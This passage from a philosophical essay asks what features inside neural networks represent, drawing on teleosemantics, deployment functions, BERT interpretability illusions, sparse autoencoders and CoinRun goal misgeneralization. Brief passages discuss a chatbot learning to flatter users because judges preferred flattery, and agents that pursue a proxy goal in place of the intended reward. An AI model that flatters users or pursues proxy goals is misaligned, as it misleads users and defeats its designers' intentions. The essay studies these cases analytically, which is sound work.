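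Williams warns that a match with one structure can be a by-product of a match with another. People probably use "violet" and "purple" in similar sentences, so a model that tracked only patterns in sentences would also place the two words close together. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, examine evidence from interventions like the one on Othello-GPT. An intervention can show that a model relies on a direction, but the model might use that direction to track either colours or how people write about them.

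### Words and their contexts

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that in simpler networks the content concerns text. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (Mallory 2023) discusses Word2Vec, an early method for producing word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict which words occur near one another. Mallory uses a version of the teleological theory on which a state's content depends on the part of the system that uses the state, and is roughly what has to be true for that part to do its job in the normal way.

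The part of Word2Vec that uses the embedding for "mayor" predicts nearby words. It succeeds if "mayor" occurs near words like "council" and "election", whether or not a given town has a mayor. Mallory concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. On this account, embeddings also have a directive side, much as an alarm call both reports a predator and prompts others to flee.

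Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this for Word2Vec, because it was trained only to predict neighbouring words and never fine-tuned to give true answers. Large language models may contain more than one kind of content. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory assumes that networks can come to represent their training data or more general features of that data, and argues that a single network may contain several kinds of representation. The "coffee" feature in Llama, which responds to the letters "coff", could then be about text while another feature in the same model is about mayors.

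### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the argument even for fine-tuned models. A frog that fails to detect flies goes hungry, so the world it represents is also the world that selects its detectors. A language model has no such contact with what it describes. During fine-tuning, a judge who knows about the world evaluates the model's answers, and only the judge's verdicts affect the weights. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the judges' own.

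Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The fly controls the frog's detector, so the detector stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are distant causes of a language model's weights, because people wrote about them, but no fire controls the model's states now. Cojocariu compares the model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who hasn't visited the terrain.

Coupling is too strong a requirement for content, however. A historian can think about Julius Caesar although he is dead, and a state can misrepresent only if it keeps its content when the thing it represents is absent. The point about borrowing is also weaker than it looks, because Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that borrowing explains how the states came to have their content rather than showing that they lack it. Cojocariu would answer that people who learn from testimony have already met many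 things for themselves. The disagreement is then about whether content requires any such encounters. Cojocariu thinks it does, because only organisms can connect with the world in the first place.

The judges are a bigger problem if content depends on what the selected states correlate with. Suppose that judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and are wrong about the facts in 30 of them. The answer they prefer agrees with their beliefs all 1,000 times and with the facts 970 times. The reasoning that favoured *grass* over *cow* would then favour *what the judges believe* over *the truth*. One could reply that the developers asked the judges for the truth, not their opinions, but this makes the content depend on what people intended.

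### Labels and the people who give them

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) treat a network's dependence on people as a source of content. They start from the philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and someone far along the chain can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. Kripke requires each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. A network presumably has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for a more abstract version that a network could satisfy.

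Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that sorts loan applicants by risk. People label its training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewards the program for matching those labels. On the proposal, this history makes the program's output mean *high risk*.

Cappelen and Dever consider a programmer, Pat, who labels three applicants "high risk" by mistake. If the label stands for whatever the labeled cases have in common, the output means *high risk or one of those three people*. If it stands for the property Pat meant to mark, the output means *high risk* and Pat made three errors. The same choice arises with the judges who were wrong about 30 pairs of answers.

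Even the way training penalises errors may affect the content. Suppose the program gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01. Of two common scoring functions, the Brier score raises the penalty by less than 2%, while log loss raises it by half, so log loss does more to discourage extreme errors. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if one group of applicants, such as bitcoin speculators, produces many extreme errors, programs trained with the two functions might represent different properties.

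Among such candidates, they would choose the account of content that gives the people interpreting the program the most knowledge. Which account does so depends partly on which applicants the bank now sees and what it does with the results. Conditions of use can therefore help determine a feature's content even in a theory that starts from training.

If we apply the proposal to the image classifier and count what the labellers intended, the label "cow" means *cow*, even if every cow in the training data stood on grass. But this does not determine the content of the unit inside the classifier, because nobody labelled the unit. The output for the dog on the lawn may therefore be wrong even if the unit correctly indicates grass. Similarly, "Ortiz" in a language model's answer might refer to Ortiz because of how people have used the name, even if no feature in the model does. Cappelen and Dever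 begin with outputs and regard internal states as a harder problem.

### Pictures and robots

Many models now receive images as well as text, and some control robots. This might give them the several routes to the same thing that Dretske wanted, like the predator's smell and outline. A feature that is active both for the word "cow" and for photographs of cows looks like a good candidate for indicating cows themselves, because the word and the photographs have little in common except what they are about.

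Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that extra kinds of input, such as images, are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network's features to indicate the world. CLIP, for example, is trained to match images with their captions. It needs to learn only which images and captions go together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason for its states to track anything further. In some other systems, engineers attach an image reader to a trained language model without changing the language model's weights. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its states have only the content they had before it was connected to the robot.

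Whether another route helps also depends on whether its errors occur in different cases from those of the first. If people write captions while looking at the photographs, someone who mistakes a plastic cow for a real one will repeat the mistake in the caption. Other writing depends less on the photographs. Farmers write about cows in barns and at market, so a feature that is active on their texts as well as on photographs of cows is less closely correlated with grass. That is a reason to interpret the feature as *cow* rather than *grass*, but it might still represent cows as a topic and not the animals themselves.

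A robot that learns to pick up mugs in rooms with posters of mugs on some walls could learn to distinguish a mug from a picture of one. A state that responded to both would sometimes send the arm towards a wall, and training that rewarded successful grasps would reduce that state's influence on the arm. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some states in these systems persist because they help the robot achieve a result in the world. Such training is closer to the frog's case than fine-tuning on judges' preferences is, but it would not help with things that a robot cannot handle, such as elections.

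### A new mayor

Suppose the company stopped collecting text in June and Lindqvist replaced Ortiz as mayor in September. In December a user asks the language model who the mayor is. The model cannot search the web, the feature is active, and it answers "Ortiz". The feature is correct if it represents what people had written by June, but wrong if it represents who is mayor when the user asks.

The feature does not indicate who is mayor in December, because it would have been just as active if Ortiz had stayed in office. Cojocariu discusses a more drastic change, in which settlers move to Mars with a language model trained on Earth. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will do so until engineers train it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states correlate with text about a world and not with the world itself. Cojocariu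 is right about what the states indicate, but a state can represent something it no longer correlates with, just as a fuel gauge with a stuck needle still represents the fuel level.

A case from Cappelen and Dever suggests how the feature could be wrong. An imaginary program called Lockdown tells people whether it is safe to go outdoors, and its "safe" is about the place where someone uses it, such as Oslo. The content of a state that represents who the mayor is could depend on time in the same way. We would then need to know whether the relevant time is that of the data or the conversation.

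The model's training is a reason to choose the time of the conversation. The training data would normally include articles from many years and about several mayors. To predict the name in an article from 2015, the model needs the mayor of 2015, not the most recent one. Training therefore favours states that help to name whoever held the office when the passage was written. The conversation takes place in December, so the right name is Lindqvist and the state misrepresents who is mayor. On this view, training determines what would make the state correct, but whether it is correct depends on the world in December. This applies to a state that represents who holds the office. If the feature represents Ortiz as a person, the mistake is in how the model connects Ortiz to the office.

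Limiting the content to the mayor at the time of the passage *up to June* would add a restriction that explains nothing about how the model learned to name mayors. One could object that training equally favoured states with this narrower content, because every article in the data dates from June or earlier. As with Fodor's late fox, no article in the data can rule it out. But June is only when the company stopped copying text, and nothing about the town or its mayor changed then.

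The argument gives a reason to reject the content *what this collection of text contains*, but not to prefer *who is mayor* to *whom people call the mayor*. By December people call Lindqvist the mayor too, so the state is wrong on either reading. Whether the state is wrong would depend on the reading only if Lindqvist had taken office and people were still calling Ortiz the mayor.

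## Do the conditions of use fix what a feature represents?

In the case of the mayor, training determined what the feature represents, and the facts in December determined only whether the representation was accurate. But training ended long before December, and people now use the model for their own purposes. One might therefore hold that a feature represents whatever its activity correlates with in the inputs people currently give the network, or whatever it must track to serve the purposes they currently use the network for.

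Looking to current inputs fits a common practice. As Chalmers notes, researchers often decide what a unit represents by finding out what typically activates it. The answer can depend heavily on which inputs they choose to test.

### One neuron, three readings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model without changing its weights, then read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated each neuron. Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret in every collection they reported, but its meaning differed each time.

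| Collection | Sentences | What the top examples shared |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia for answering questions | 58,645 | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone took an object out of a bag or pocket |

To see how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some the top ten for a random direction, and some ten random sentences. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

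The result for random directions is more worrying. There is no reason to think training shaped a randomly chosen direction to pick out a topic, yet such directions were as easy to interpret as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences lie close together in the model's activations, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a subject. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions, so the extreme cluster changes with the collection. Some of the patterns were probably imaginary, since the most generous judge found nearly three times as many per direction as the strictest.

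In a further test that didn't rely on people spotting patterns, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by each neuron's activation and counted 915 common words, or parts of words, in each group. They checked whether a word became steadily more frequent, or steadily rarer, from the lowest group to the highest, which would happen by chance in 1.7% of cases. It happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word within a single collection, but for only 1.9% of pairs in all four collections. That is still far more than the one pair in about 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent. So a few of these correlations hold when the text changes, but most don't.

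*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* studies an old, small model, and the problem may be milder elsewhere. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the problem may not affect its own results: it studies neurons that make one particular next word more probable, and its text comes from many sources. It concedes that a neuron could still mislead if its strongest responses all came from one kind of text. The first reason seems stronger, because the weights fix which word a neuron favours, whatever the input. But it relies on the neuron's effect on the output, which the view that current inputs fix content ignores.

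### Features that exist only for some samples

Neuron 221 was at least there before anyone chose the sentences. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, the text they choose also helps to determine which features they find. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the standard form:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations in some layer of the model, and z lists the strengths of the autoencoder's features, most of which should be zero. The function σ keeps the strengths from being negative, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h from z. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ until ĥ is close to h on average, over whatever text the researcher supplies.

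The choice of text matters because an autoencoder is trained to reduce its average error over that text. For example, an autoencoder might have room for one more feature. A football feature would reduce the error by 2 units on each passage about football, and a feature for blood-thinning drugs would reduce it by 5 units on each passage about those drugs. In ordinary web text, with 4% of passages on football and 0.1% on the drugs, the average reduction is 0.08 for football and 0.005 for the drugs, so the autoencoder learns the football feature. In medical text, with 0.1% on football and 6% on the drugs, the average reductions are 0.002 and 0.3, so it learns the drug feature, even though the language model is the same.

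*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders fitted only to medical text had features that were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders fitted to broader text.

Autoencoders trained on the same text can still learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted autoencoders to the same model and data and changed only their random starting weights. When they used 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They concluded that such a set of features is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) also treats this instability as a reason to doubt that the model itself has one set of features.

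More recent work is a little more hopeful. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features recur more reliably when the autoencoder is trained on more activations, although it can reconstruct activations well with far fewer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests that groups of features may be more stable than their members. Two training runs might find the same group of directions but divide it into different features. If so, what a single feature represents has no answer until someone has chosen how to divide the group.

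### Whose inputs count?

If the investigator's text fixed a feature's content, nobody could mislabel a feature by choosing the wrong text. Neuron 221 would represent questions about songs for a researcher who read Quora and dated events for one who read Wikipedia, and the two would have nothing to disagree about. Bolukbasi and colleagues would then have had no illusion to report, since each reading was true of its own collection. They clearly thought a reading could fit its collection perfectly and still be mistaken. The investigator's text is better treated as evidence about whatever does fix the content, and the obvious candidate is the text that users supply.

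Users, however, differ from one another as much as the four collections do. If a question-and-answer site and a publisher of novels ran the same model, neuron 221 would correlate with songs at one company and with pockets at the other. If we pooled their inputs, the heavier user's inputs would determine what the neuron represents, as with the two sets of photographs. A researcher usually wouldn't know which user that was, because companies don't publish what their customers type.

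Counting every input the network could receive would keep a feature's content from changing, because frozen weights determine the response to each input. But nearly all possible strings of characters are gibberish, and a feature might well respond most strongly to gibberish that nobody will ever type. Counting only sensible inputs brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that ordinary text collections cover only narrow slices of the English sentences one could write.

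Someone who uses a feature to warn of problems still needs to know what it indicates among current inputs. But that is no reason to think the feature represents different things in different settings. A fuel gauge still represents the fuel level in a car with a faulty sensor.

### Deployment functions

The other view looks to people's purposes, from which *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* derives the functions of a network's parts. Its author is the philosopher Iwan Williams, and the programme of a conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), lists his talk for 2 July. He published the proposal as a short abstract, which defines two kinds of function:

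- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the chatbot's function is to answer them, even if it was trained only to predict text. If a feature helps the chatbot answer them by carrying information about who holds an office, then the feature's function is to carry that information, and the feature represents who holds the office.

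Hurshman worries that engineers know too little about a network's parts to give them functions. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing of the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates make it survive. Williams concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. In the same way, a user's purpose for a whole network can give functions to parts the user doesn't know about.

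Williams sets three requirements for a theory of functions in AI systems. First, it should allow a part to malfunction. The philosopher Robert Cummins's weaker notion of function does not allow this, because it counts whatever a part contributes to some capacity of the whole as the part's function. Second, the theory should allow a state to misrepresent. On Williams's proposal, a feature misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry and the system performs badly as a result. Third, the theory should fit the explanations researchers want. Selected functions from training and deployment functions both meet the first two requirements. Williams thinks only deployment functions meet the third, because predicting failures and repairing bad behaviour depend on what a part does for the present task.

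In an earlier paper on language models and the world, Williams argues that a model's training history, rather than its use, determines its task. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people have heard the news. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but correct if its task is to predict the next word, because most people still write "Warsaw". On his account, fine-tuning for true answers can give the model the task of answering truly, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. On the deployment view, a tourist office that puts the purely predictive model on its website gives it the task of naming capitals, so "Warsaw" is wrong.

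Williams describes a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), who found directions in two language models that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of cities. Pushing a model's activations away from a city's true position made the model much worse at naming the country the city is in. Williams objected that both models were trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have scored their answers by how probable they were as text, not by whether they were true. If a model's use sets the standard for its answers, this objection fails wherever people use such a model to answer geography questions.

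This leaves his other objection unanswered. Chen and colleagues tested only the real map and not its rivals, such as a pattern in which place names people mention together. Answering the objection would require moving the activations closer to each candidate in turn and seeing which change helps more. The test needs cases where the candidates predict different results, and Williams suggests Australia, which people may well mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If deployment functions fix content, which candidate does better could depend on the use, since a company that wants natural-sounding text would score the same experiment differently from one that wants true answers.

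### One network with many purposes

Suppose a cattle farmer uses the image classifier to find cows, and a landscape gardener, who has noticed that the label "cow" turns up whenever there is a lawn, uses it to find lawns. Each purpose gives the classifier a deployment function. The unit that is active for grass helps the gardener by carrying information about grass, and it helps the farmer, whose cows are nearly all on pasture, by carrying information about cows. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the unit's activity is right for the gardener and wrong for the farmer. If both submit that photograph, a single activation may even have two contents, one true and the other false.

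Williams could accept this and say that a feature has a content only relative to a use. We already judge tools this way. If a screwdriver bends while someone is prising open a tin of paint, it has failed as a lever, but we wouldn't call it a bad screwdriver. But then a public list of features could not give each feature a single label, because the label would have to mention the use. This is manageable for a classifier with two customers, but each feature of a chatbot with millions of users, who ask it for facts, short stories and jokes, would have an enormous number of contents.

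Ranking the purposes, with the developer's first, would bring back the problem of cases like the tourist office, where the present use was supposed to prevail over whatever the model was made for. Williams's definition also mentions designing, deploying and using without ranking them. P1's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, the page of a Danish research programme in which Williams takes part, still lists as a question what role the intentions of users and designers play in shaping the functions of components.

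The conflict between developers' and users' aims is sharper when the use is harmful. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and a feature that is active for deceptive requests makes the chatbot refuse. The refusal serves the developer's aims but frustrates the fraudster's, so the fraudster would benefit from a fault that disabled the feature. Letting the fraudster's aims help determine what the feature represents would not endorse them, just as saying that a crowbar is for breaking into houses does not endorse burglary. The two aims also need not give the feature different contents. It carries information about deception for the developer, and it may have no function for the fraudster because it contributes nothing to the fraud.

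Unwanted behaviour is a harder case for the proposal. A chatbot might learn in training to flatter its users because the judges preferred flattering answers, although no developer or user ever wanted flattery. Suppose one feature tracks what the user would like to hear, and its only effect is to make answers more flattering. It contributes to nothing that anyone designs, deploys or uses the chatbot for, so on this proposal it has no deployment function and represents nothing. Yet a researcher who wants to predict failures would hope to find and describe just this sort of feature. An account based on training history can easily describe it, since training kept the feature because it carried information about the user's wishes. Williams could reply that a researcher can describe what the feature indicates without giving it a content. But then researchers need something other than deployment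 functions to predict failures, which is one of the purposes he says deployment functions serve best.

However, an intention cannot give a feature just any content. If a gambler uses a language model to predict lottery numbers, the model has the deployment function of predicting them, but none of its features carries information about the next draw. So no feature contributes to that function, and none represents the winning numbers. It is also not much of a problem that intentions themselves have content, because, as with the people who label photographs, nobody is trying to explain how content first arose.

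### Two networks with the same weights

Judging what a feature represents by training history can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by present use, even when two networks are identical inside. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such a pair, of which only one was fine-tuned. The difference is clearest when one network had no training at all. Suppose a company trains a classifier, and a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same weights. If the network has a million weights, each stored in 16 binary digits, and every setting is equally likely, the odds against this are 2^16,000,000 to 1. Although it will never happen in practice, the case isolates what history contributes.

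The living counterpart is Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 as an exact duplicate of himself created by lightning in a swamp. Swampman talks as Davidson does and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. But if content comes from past selection or learning, he has no beliefs about them or anything else, which many philosophers find absurd.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* defends the appeal to history against this reaction. It cites a similar case from Dretske, in which a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. Dretske expected people to agree that the duplicate's fuel gauge does not represent the level in the tank, because nothing gave it the function of showing that level. The paper adds a hiker who finds a rock that happens to be shaped like Davidson's house. The hiker could use the rock to work out facts about the house, but the answers would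 be right only by a fluke. On this view, Swampman's brain matches the world by the same kind of luck, so we can assign it contents for convenience, but it has none of its own.

The paper also considers Davidson and Swampman on another planet somewhat like Earth. We could tell which of Davidson's judgements there were false, because we know which things on Earth shaped his concepts, but we could not do this for Swampman. His brain could equally be a very bad model of some bizarre world, and the only reason to connect it with ours is that he happens to be here.

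This last reason is stronger for a network than for Swampman. A network is "here" because people have installed it to do something. Suppose Dretske drives the duplicate Tercel for a month and buys petrol whenever the needle is low. It is then hard to deny that the gauge has something to do with the fuel and would be wrong if it stuck. Deployment functions explain this, and they give the chance classifier the same contents as the trained one whenever people use both in the same way.

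A theory based on history can reach nearly the same result if it counts what happens after the accident. According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he learns from feedback. A classifier with frozen weights cannot learn, but Williams's earlier paper lists another process that Shea accepts as a source of functions, in which a behaviour helps the system that produces it to persist. If a company keeps the chance classifier running because it labels cows correctly, and would otherwise have deleted it, its labelling has helped it to persist. After a few months, both theories could give the two classifiers similar contents, and would differ mainly over what the chance classifier represented on its first day.

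Networks with identical weights are also common, because developers copy them. The file that a customer downloads has usually never been trained itself. If a feature needed its own training history to represent something, hardly any network in use would represent anything. Anyone who thinks training history fixes content therefore has to allow that a copy inherits the original's history, as a gene's function passes from parent to offspring. The copy's weights, unlike the lucky duplicate's, depend on that training, so if training had produced different weights, the copy would have had those instead.

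A copied network keeps its history but not its first owner's purposes, and the people who receive it may not know that history. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) lists among the standard objections to historical theories that they make contents hard to know. The objection there concerns organisms, but it applies at least as well to networks, since companies often release weights without the training data. Users' purposes are no easier to discover when strangers run the copies on their own machines.

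### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark's own argument is against philosophers who keep the idea that functions fix content but base those functions on present facts. He discusses Timothy Schroeder, for whom a state represents what some system would correct it towards, and Bence Nanay, for whom a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about that thing would help the organism's fitness. Both theories depend on what would happen under certain conditions, and Hundertmark asks which conditions.

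If the conditions of use are the ones the organism is actually in, its states lose their content too easily. A person in a completely dark room may have a visual hallucination. Nothing in the room would lead the visual system to correct it, so on Schroeder's theory the hallucination has no content. An animal in a sheltered breeding programme may have offspring whatever it does, so on Nanay's theory the states that guide its movements represent nothing.

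The relevant conditions might instead be standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include the film. Likewise, the visual system of the person in the dark room would correct its states under standard conditions, with open eyes and enough light. But Hundertmark argues that standard conditions are those in which everything works as designed, and that an organism's design comes from past selection. A theory that relies on standard conditions therefore still depends on history.

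Schroeder's theory would have trouble with a frozen classifier even in good light, since nothing in the classifier corrects a wrong activation. The proposal about deployment functions suits networks better, but it faces the same choice. Williams writes that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to the system's function. On the website for dog owners, only 30% of the photographs that activate the unit show cows. If the owner uses the classifier to label the animals there, the unit makes the labels worse. It contributes nothing to labelling, so it has no function of indicating cows, and its activity for a dog on a lawn is not a misrepresentation. If its characteristic contribution is instead the one it made to photographs of farms, we need a standard for favouring farms over the website, and the obvious one is the training.

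For an artefact, unlike an organism, people can avoid this problem by saying what the standard conditions are. Hundertmark allows that a theory without history might supply its own account of these conditions, and users' present intentions could provide one because they are not a selection process. If the farmer wants to find cows on a farm, then farms are the standard conditions. But few users have intentions this precise. The owner of the dog website probably wants correct labels for whatever members upload, which makes lawns part of the standard conditions. The label "cow" on the dog's picture is then wrong, but this gives no reason to say that the unit inside the classifier has represented a cow.

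## When the inputs change and the network does not, has the feature made an error?

Cows and grass appeared together in the training data, but the dog owners' website often has grass without cows. The unit's weights have not changed, and it still activates for grass. Either its content was *cow* all along and it is now often wrong, or its content was *grass* and it is as accurate as before, in which case the people who took it for a cow detector were mistaken.

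More measurements of the unit's activity cannot settle this, because both descriptions fit the same activity. They differ in the standard for judging it, so we have to ask what in the training, if anything, made one property the standard and not the other.

### A coin at the end of every level

A computer game gives a cleaner case than photographs because researchers control where everything is. In CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. The level generator always puts the coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles,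 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A few exceptions in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect when the coin was always in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Agents trained on these levels found coins anywhere, presumably because an agent that ran to the end without looking would have missed some coins in training. Small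 exceptions did not help as much in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

These experiments measured what the agents did, not what any single feature represented. But suppose that one feature in the CoinRun agent is active whenever the level continues to the right, and that its activity makes the character run right. In training, the coin was always to the right too. In a test level, the character jumps over a coin and keeps running right while the feature stays active. The feature is wrong if it represents that the coin is to the right, but correct if it represents that the level continues to the right. It might also be only an instruction to go right, which could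 be unwise but could not be false.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned the objective "move right". They count this as a failure because the agent acts competently but earns little of the reward its designers intended. They define failure by the designers' intentions, so their definition leaves open what the agent's own states represent.

### Habit or law

Dretske held that a state carries no information about a property that accompanies it by accident. So one might argue that the link between cows and grass was an accident of the data, and that the unit therefore never carried information about cows.

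The coin does not fit this hope, because its position follows from a rule in the program, which would have put the coin at the far right of any further level too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske required only something more than coincidence for indication, not a law of nature. The rule in the program easily meets that standard. Photographers' habits meet it less well, but they are not coincidences either. People photograph cows where farmers keep them, so one more picture of a cow in the training data would probably have shown grass.

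The unit is connected to cows through grass. The weights link the unit to grass, and this link holds for any photograph as long as the weights stay the same. The habits of farmers and photographers link grass to cows, and this link holds only where those habits do. The website breaks the second link but not the first, just as squirrels that learn to ring doorbells break the link between the bell and visitors.

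Whether a link counts as lawful also depends on the reference class. The coin's position is a law in the original game, but an accident if we include every version a programmer could make by changing one line.

Whether the correlation in training was lawful or coincidental makes little difference to whether the feature has made an error. Suppose the developers bought their cow pictures from an agency that stamps its name in the corner of every picture, and bought the rest elsewhere. The stamp then went with cows only by accident. By Dretske's standard, a unit that responds to the stamp carried no information about cows, while a unit that responds to grass perhaps did. But both units fail in the same way when the pictures change, and the lawfulness of the old correlation is no reason to call only one of the failures an error.

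### Which of two equally good properties?

If two properties predict the label equally well, something other than the label has to determine which one the network uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this with artificial images in *What shapes feature representations?* Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers of the time, on sets in which two properties always matched, so that, for example, every triangle was red. Then they froze each network and trained a linear decoder to recover shape, colour and texture from its activations.

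One of the two matched properties was always much easier to recover than the other: colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same when a decoder recovered the properties from an untrained network. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to recover after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. Langosco and colleagues also found a preference for colour in the maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

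A further experiment by Hermann and Lampinen shows that a network can rely more on the worse of two predictors. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. An easy property of the first 16 digits, which a single layer can compute, matched the label with a frequency that the researchers varied. A harder property of the other 16, which needs several layers, matched it 90% of the time. To see which property the network relied on, they tested it on strings in which only one of the two was still informative. The network already relied more on the easy property when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

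So we can't work out what a network's features respond to by asking which property best predicted the labels. This evidence comes from small networks and artificial data, and a decoder shows what information is present, not whether the network uses it. But Gairola and colleagues (2026) found that scores dropped when familiar objects appeared in unusual combinations, which suggests that larger and newer networks also rely on whatever usually accompanies an object.

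The matched images are also a problem for the view that the training run alone fixes content. Suppose the labels are numbers from 1 to 7. If shape and colour always match, the same list of numbers records both, and the training run is identical whichever of them the labellers had in mind. The number 3 could mean *triangle* and not *red* only because of what the labellers would have done with a blue triangle. The coin is different, because the game's program rewards contact with the coin and would have done so wherever the coin was, whatever anyone intended.

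### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have a standard way to handle two properties that always occur together, which Elliott Sober introduced in 1984 with the example of a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes the toy as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. It contains balls of several sizes, and the smallest are all green. After some shaking, only small green balls have reached the bottom. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them for being small rather than for being green, because their size let them through.

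Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains that there is "selection for" a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Fodor had argued that without a mind or a law, nothing could make it true that one of two coinciding traits was selected for. He conceded that the mechanism does settle this in the toy that sorts balls by size, since a big green ball would have got stuck and a small red one would have fallen through. Sober replied that nature has mechanisms too.

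Training is also a mechanism, and we know exactly how it works. Unlike the toy, it eliminates nothing, but Luque argues that selection does not need elimination. If one pair of birds on a rich island digests food twice as fast as the rest, its genes spread even though every bird survives and breeds. This only partly supports the comparison between training and the toy, because Luque's birds leave copies of themselves and features in training do not.

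Some cases are easy to settle in the toy. If the files with cows happened to have longer names, training selected units that were active for files with long names, but not because the names were long, since the network never receives them. Grass and cows are harder, because both contributed to the selection. The grass made the unit active, and the cow was the reason the label was "cow" and training strengthened the unit's connections. The connection to the label grew only because grass and cow appeared together. An empty lawn would have activated the unit but weakened that connection, and a cow in a barn would have left the unit inactive and its connections unchanged.

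The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its oxygen uptake, which lets it reach higher ground and better pasture, which makes it healthier. Natural selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, since each was a means to the next. In CoinRun, too, running right brought the character to the coin, so it was not a by-product like the balls' colour.

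In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, keys open chests, and only opening chests brings a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed the ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half of them were useless. Collecting keys had caused the rewards in training, so we can say that training selected the agent for it. But training equally selected the agent for opening chests, so we can't use the distinction to decide which of the two a feature is about.

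Some philosophers try to answer this with different counterfactuals. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes their argument for a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. If dark specks had not been correlated with flies, the frog's detector would not have evolved. If flies had been correlated with red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. These philosophers conclude that the detector represents flies. By the same reasoning, if cows had always stood on sand, training would have produced a unit for sand, so the unit we have represents cows.

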